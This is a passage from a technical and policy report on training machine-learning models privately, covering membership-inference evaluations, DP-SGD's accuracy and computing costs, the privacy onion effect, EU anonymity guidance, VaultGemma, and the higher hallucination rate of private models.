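| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10⁸ | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for the highest accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
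| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

For the methods without guarantees, the conventional evaluation understated leakage from the most exposed records by a factor of 7 to 55. It also ranked these methods wrongly, since DFKD looked the safest of them on random images but was second worst on canaries. Some earlier researchers had judged methods of this kind private because the synthetic images didn't look like the training data.

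DP-SGD did far better at similar accuracy, even though its ε gave no meaningful guarantee. This is some of the best evidence for light noise, but raising DP-SGD's accuracy by less than one percentage point increased the share of canaries the attack found from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this second DP-SGD model and appeared to leak less, but its canaries' duplicates were in the training data only half the time. When the duplicates were always included, the attack found 99.7% of the canaries.

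The low figures for DP-SGD come from known attacks. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA because they knew of no better attack on a finished DP-SGD model, and they ran it with three kinds of canary. Mitchell and colleagues later found that, in a language model trained with very little noise, synthetic emails exposed a leak that older kinds of canary had missed.

The sceptics' best evidence is also based on rates for the whole training set. Jebreel and Sánchez's true-positive rate of 0.5% for their best-defended CIFAR-10 model could come from an attack that fully exposes 100 training images and guesses randomly about the rest.

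### Whether canaries exaggerate the risk

Defenders of these methods can reply that hardly anyone's record resembles a photograph with a random wrong label. Modi and colleagues similarly argue that audits that insert gradients directly can overstate the risk in realistic settings. A developer can rule out such attacks by computing all the gradients and publishing no intermediate versions of the model. Modi and colleagues suggest that developers aim for low measured leakage as well as a good proven ε, while accepting that the measured value can change over time and doesn't guarantee security.

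Canaries overstate the risk to a typical record, but it is less clear whether they overstate the risk to the most exposed real record. Aerni and colleagues found that they didn't on undefended CIFAR-10 models, but did not make the comparison for defended ones. SELENA's designers thought that mislabelled records with near-duplicates would be rare in practice. Aerni and colleagues did find a few in CIFAR-10, such as a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". The SSL canaries came from a different image collection, so perhaps no real CIFAR-10 image is as exposed as they were. All these results come from one dataset. A developer should therefore report leakage for both typical records and canaries, and explain why the canaries are a fair stand-in for the most unusual people in the data.

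### Removing the most exposed records

A developer who knows which records are most exposed might retrain without them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They used 200,000 models to rank the 50,000 images by how often LiRA correctly identified whether each was in the training set, then removed the top 5,000.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA originally found 1.5% of members. It found only 0.1% among the 45,000 images the researchers planned to keep, so removing the others should have reduced the leak by a factor of 15. But when the researchers trained new models on those 45,000 images, LiRA found 0.6% of members, which means some images that had been safe were now exposed.

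Carlini and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, whose decision boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If those are removed, the next closest examples determine the boundary. In a neural network, an unusual image can similarly be masked by a few even more unusual ones that resemble it. For the ten images whose exposure rose most (excluding those with duplicates), removing 25 chosen images had more than half the effect of removing all 5,000.

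They also tested three other explanations. The exposure scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed almost perfectly, so chance wasn't the cause. Removing 5,000 random images didn't change the leak, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause either. Adding 5,000 unrelated outliers didn't make the remaining images safe again, which ruled out the idea that removing outliers had freed space in the model to memorise other images.

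The result of an attack test therefore applies only to the exact training set the developer used. A patient whose record seemed safe in one version of a model may be exposed in the next because other patients withdrew their data. An attacker might request the deletion of chosen records to expose someone else. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because it limits each record's influence on the model regardless of what else is in the dataset.

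### The test regulators apply

In the European Union, an anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, the main data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, set out the test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data it was trained on, the likelihood of obtaining their personal data is "insignificant", whether by extraction from the model or through answers to queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

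The EDPB's standard is closer to Aerni and colleagues' approach than to an average over the training set. It also covers "probabilistic" extraction, whereas Domingo-Ferrer asks whether an attacker can be certain. The EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model and lets them expect more testing of a public model than of an internal one. It lists regularization and differential privacy as measures to examine, but requires neither and sets no maximum ε or attack success rate. It warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

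France's regulator, CNIL, gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It says developers will need to run attack tests in most cases. Warning signs include rare records, duplicates, overfitting, fine-tuning on personal data and training without differential privacy. CNIL suggests removing rare records as one remedy, but because of the onion effect, a developer who does so should test the new model too.

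If someone later extracts personal data from a model that its developer considered anonymous, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. A developer who did a sufficient, well-documented analysis may not be liable if the attack was unforeseeable and they respond properly, but CNIL can still order them to retrain or remove the model.

The most recent guidance is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which covers anonymised data in general. It was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a whole dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying each person in it is insignificant, though it need not be zero. The possible attackers include neighbours, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Contractual bans can only supplement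 technical protection, so a licence that forbids attacks on a model would not be enough by itself. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment as attacks improve, since data that was once anonymous can become personal again.

One of the draft's tests resembles differential privacy. An assessor can test whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data by producing the anonymised result with and without his records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from general patterns in the population. The assessor checks one inference at a time, whereas differential privacy limits how much any inference can depend on one record.

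### Which claims need a proof

Experiments can show that a model leaks, that one defence allows more leakage than another under the same attack, or, in a privacy audit, that ε is at least a certain value. They can also estimate how well a particular attack works, within sampling error. If an attack finds none of 500 independent canaries, its true success rate on such canaries could still be about 0.6%. Testing more canaries would lower that figure but wouldn't show how much a different attack could find.

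A developer needs a proof to claim that no attack can exceed a given success rate, that untested records are also safe, or that the protection will hold when attacks improve.

A proof is useful only if the limit it puts on leakage is low. With an ε above 10⁸, the only evidence that DP-SGD protects anyone comes from experiments. Even a small ε may not satisfy the EDPB's test if the guarantee covers single records and one person's secret appears in dozens of them.

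## What the noise costs in accuracy and computing

DP-SGD takes more computing and lowers accuracy, which can make a model unusable despite its privacy proof. How much accuracy is lost depends mainly on how many records the developer has and whether training can start from a public model.

### Why noise makes training harder

DP-SGD adds separate noise to every weight. With batches of B records, d weights, a noise multiplier σ and a clipping length C, the noise in each averaged update has a total length of about

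$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

The average of the clipped gradients, which carries the useful signal, is never longer than C. In a network with a million weights and σ = 1, the noise has length 10C with batches of 100 records, which overwhelms the signal, but only 0.1C with batches of 10,000.

Larger batches also use each record more often, so beyond some point σ has to rise to keep the same ε. The noise is close to its minimum when every batch contains all N records. In that case, μ is √T/σ after T steps, so the noise in each update has length C√(Td)/(Nμ). For a million weights, 1,000 steps and μ = 1, that length is 0.63C with 50,000 records and 32C with 1,000. A small hospital therefore can't solve the problem with computing power alone and needs more records, fewer trained weights or fewer steps. Ponomareva and colleagues advise developers to ask how much data and computing they need,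 rather than whether differential privacy will work.

Clipping also distorts the updates. Suppose nine records in a batch each push a weight up by 1, and one unusual record pushes it down by 20. Ordinary training moves the weight down, because the total is −11. If C is 1, clipping reduces the unusual record's push from 20 to 1, so the total becomes +8 and the weight moves up. A larger C would preserve more of the unusual record's influence but would need proportionally more noise.

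### Image models trained from scratch

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) showed in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that much of the accuracy loss under DP-SGD came from unsuitable training methods. At ε = 8, they raised a 40-layer network's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 50.8% to 79.7%. Many researchers had expected large networks to do badly with DP-SGD because the noise grows with the number of weights.

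More than half of that gain came from group normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals using one image at a time. The usual method, batch normalization, mixes information from different images, so DP-SGD can't limit each image's influence. Another seven percentage points came from averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping. Each image still contributes at most C, so the copies add computing time without weakening the privacy guarantee.

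With larger batches and more copies, the network reached 81.4% on the official test images. At ε = 1, De and colleagues reached at most 56.8%, below the 60.3% that Tramèr and Boneh had achieved with hand-designed image features. Networks of the same type exceed 95% without privacy, and Modi and colleagues put the best non-private result above 99%. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, De and colleagues reached 32.4% at ε = 8, when the non-private record was 91.0%. They tuned their settings on the private data without counting this towards ε, so their results look slightly better than they should.

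A later method, from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), beat both of these approaches on CIFAR-10, according to Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. It starts from a network trained on randomly generated images, which contain nobody's data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD, but acknowledges that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger, so the same ε doesn't mean the same privacy in that comparison.

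### Starting from a public model

A developer can avoid much of the accuracy loss by starting from a model trained without noise on public data and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private records. The public model already recognises many useful features, so the private training only adjusts it. When De and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 rose from 56.8% to 94.7%. They also pretrained a network on four billion other images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 84.4% at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% without noise.

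These tests may overstate how useful public data is for medicine, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both show everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues found that one public model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without training on it, but did no better than guessing on EyePACS, a collection of eye photographs used to diagnose diabetic damage.

They then trained on about 35,000 of the eye photographs. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis.

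| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, no public data | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.693 |
| ImageNet network, final layer trained | 0.677 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.732 |
| ImageNet network, all weights trained | 0.693 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.836 |

Public pretraining helped a lot here at ε = 3 and above, though the best published non-private result, from a different model, is 0.951. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, the ImageNet network with all weights trained had an AUC of 0.785, hardly better than the 0.782 for hand-designed features. Two networks pretrained on larger public collections reached 0.806 and 0.863. Several of De and colleagues' improvements did not carry over. For example, training on altered copies usually made the eye results worse.

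The ε values in these tests apply to each image. The X-ray collection has about 3.5 images per patient, so an ε of 1 per image gives the average patient a weaker guarantee, with an ε of about 3.5.

### Whether public data is really public

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised this approach in a position paper. Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, repeat the complaint that the public images in these tests often resemble the private ones. Another objection is that information on the web can still raise privacy concerns. McKenna, Huang and colleagues cite the position paper in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) when they warn that developers often collect web text without its writers' explicit consent.

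Adding noise during fine-tuning doesn't protect people whose writing was used in pretraining. A hospital that fine-tunes a public language model with ε = 1 protects its patients' notes, but it gives no guarantee about an address the model had already memorised. Calling the result a "private model" would be misleading. In De and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the four billion "public" images were an internal Google collection, so "public" meant only that the guarantee didn't cover them.

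Despite this objection, the guarantee still holds for the hospital's patients, as long as their records weren't also in the public data. But private fine-tuning loses little accuracy and needs little extra computing partly because it leaves the people in the public data unprotected.

### A language model trained with noise from the start

Google avoided this problem with VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with about a billion weights, released in September 2025. The company trained it entirely with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token collection as an earlier Gemma model (VaultGemma Team, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can therefore identify at most about 0.74% of the training sequences.

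Protecting individual sequences is a weakness because a long document fills several of them, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. By the simplest group-privacy rule, ε rises to 4 for two copies, which is still a meaningful guarantee, and to 14 for seven, which gives almost no protection against inferring membership. In their announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend protecting each user instead when developers know which data belongs to whom.

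Training used 100,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. By the formula above, the noise in each update had a length of about 0.04C. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,024 sequences, the length would have been about 19C.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without noise, Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion weights).

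| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from noise.

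To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma Team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no copies, even when they allowed 10% of the text to differ. Every Gemma model trained without noise had memorised some passages. The result is good evidence against widespread copying in VaultGemma, but the test used only short prompts, and Cooper and colleagues found that longer ones can reveal much more memorised text.

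Google doesn't appear to have released a successor. A June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), instead covered fine-tuning Gemma models on private data.

### Planning a private training run

Google planned VaultGemma using scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss depends on its size and training. McKenna and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. A developer can use their results as follows:

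1. Fix the number of records, the target ε and the amount of computing available.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that would use up that computing. Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens processed operations.
3. Calculate how much noise each combination needs to reach the target ε.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones and need much larger batches. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy.

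More computing also eventually stops helping much. With records from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations. To train a billion-weight model well, they suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

By their formula, training VaultGemma took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Non-private training with the same computing could produce a model with about 50 billion weights, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight.

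### Missing facts and invented ones

VaultGemma did especially badly on general knowledge. This is partly an intended effect of the privacy guarantee, since a model that learns almost nothing from any single sequence can't learn a fact that appears only once. Ideally it would say nothing about that fact, but Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found that private models tend to make something up instead (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026).

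Researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 articles related to AI that were too new to be in its original training data. They then asked the model to write articles on the same topics and used another language model to check each claim against the originals. Without noise, 37.7% of the claims about AI topics were correct. This fell to 33.8% with noise at ε = 16 and 31.6% with more noise at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned no new facts about these topics at ε = 8.

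The drop at ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant in the automated test, but human reviewers also found a difference. In the more accurate articles they checked, the original article supported 54% of claims from the model without noise and 32% from the model with ε = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reveal the problem. On science topics, the model trained with noise often had better perplexity but made more factual errors. A hospital that checked only perplexity could release a model that generates false details about patients' treatment.

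### Who bears the loss

The limit on what a model learns from one person also limits what it can learn from a small group. If training has a privacy loss of μ for each record, the loss for k records together is at most kμ. Suppose μ is 0.1 and ten patients in the training set have a rare complication. Their combined μ is at most 1, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has at most a 1.8% chance of detecting that all ten were included. The weights are so similar with and without these patients that the model can't have learned much from them about the complication. A thousand patients with a common disease can have far more influence.

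Clipping adds to the problem when a rare group's gradients are unusually large, as in the earlier example where nine ordinary records outweighed one unusual one. Modi and colleagues call the tension between privacy and fairness well known. If Feldman is right about rare examples, adding noise often reduces accuracy most for the people whose records would be most exposed without it.

Average accuracy can hide this loss. If 1% of patients have the complication and accuracy for them falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Developers should report accuracy separately for small groups and, where possible, collect more records from them.

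### What price would change each view

Domingo-Ferrer's objection to noise is strongest when noise lowers accuracy by ten percentage points or more, as it still does for image models trained from scratch. The objection is much weaker when a suitable public model is available to fine-tune. Noise lowered accuracy by about four points at ε = 1 and two at ε = 8 when fine-tuning on ImageNet, and by about three at ε = 8 for the best eye model. Sceptics could accept losses of that size unless they think even one point is too much, as Jebreel and colleagues do for rare diseases.

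The case for light noise depends on strong privacy guarantees greatly reducing accuracy. At ε = 1, the best eye model's AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.693, which is a good reason to consider lighter noise. If better methods reduced that loss to 0.01 or 0.02, developers would have little reason to choose an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

Light noise may also hamper language model pretraining more than its supporters expect. McKenna and colleagues found that even at ε = 1,000, which adds little noise, the best balance between model size and the amount of training text was closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to the balance without noise.

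Adding noise after training saves computing, but its privacy proof covers only simple models, such as a final layer on top of a frozen public network. In the eye test, training only that layer reduced the AUC from 0.836 to 0.732, even without noise. DP-SGD on all the weights scored 0.792 at ε = 3 and 0.693 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, adding noise to the finished layer could therefore do better if the noise lowered the AUC by less than about 0.04. The case for this approach would be stronger if public networks provided features that suited medical images.

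When noise makes a model much less accurate or requires much more computing, supporters of strict privacy guarantees would rather the developer collected more data, trained fewer weights or kept the model on a server than published it with less noise. This position is harder to defend if clinics can't use a model on someone else's server and the only version private enough to publish misses tumours that an ordinary model would find.
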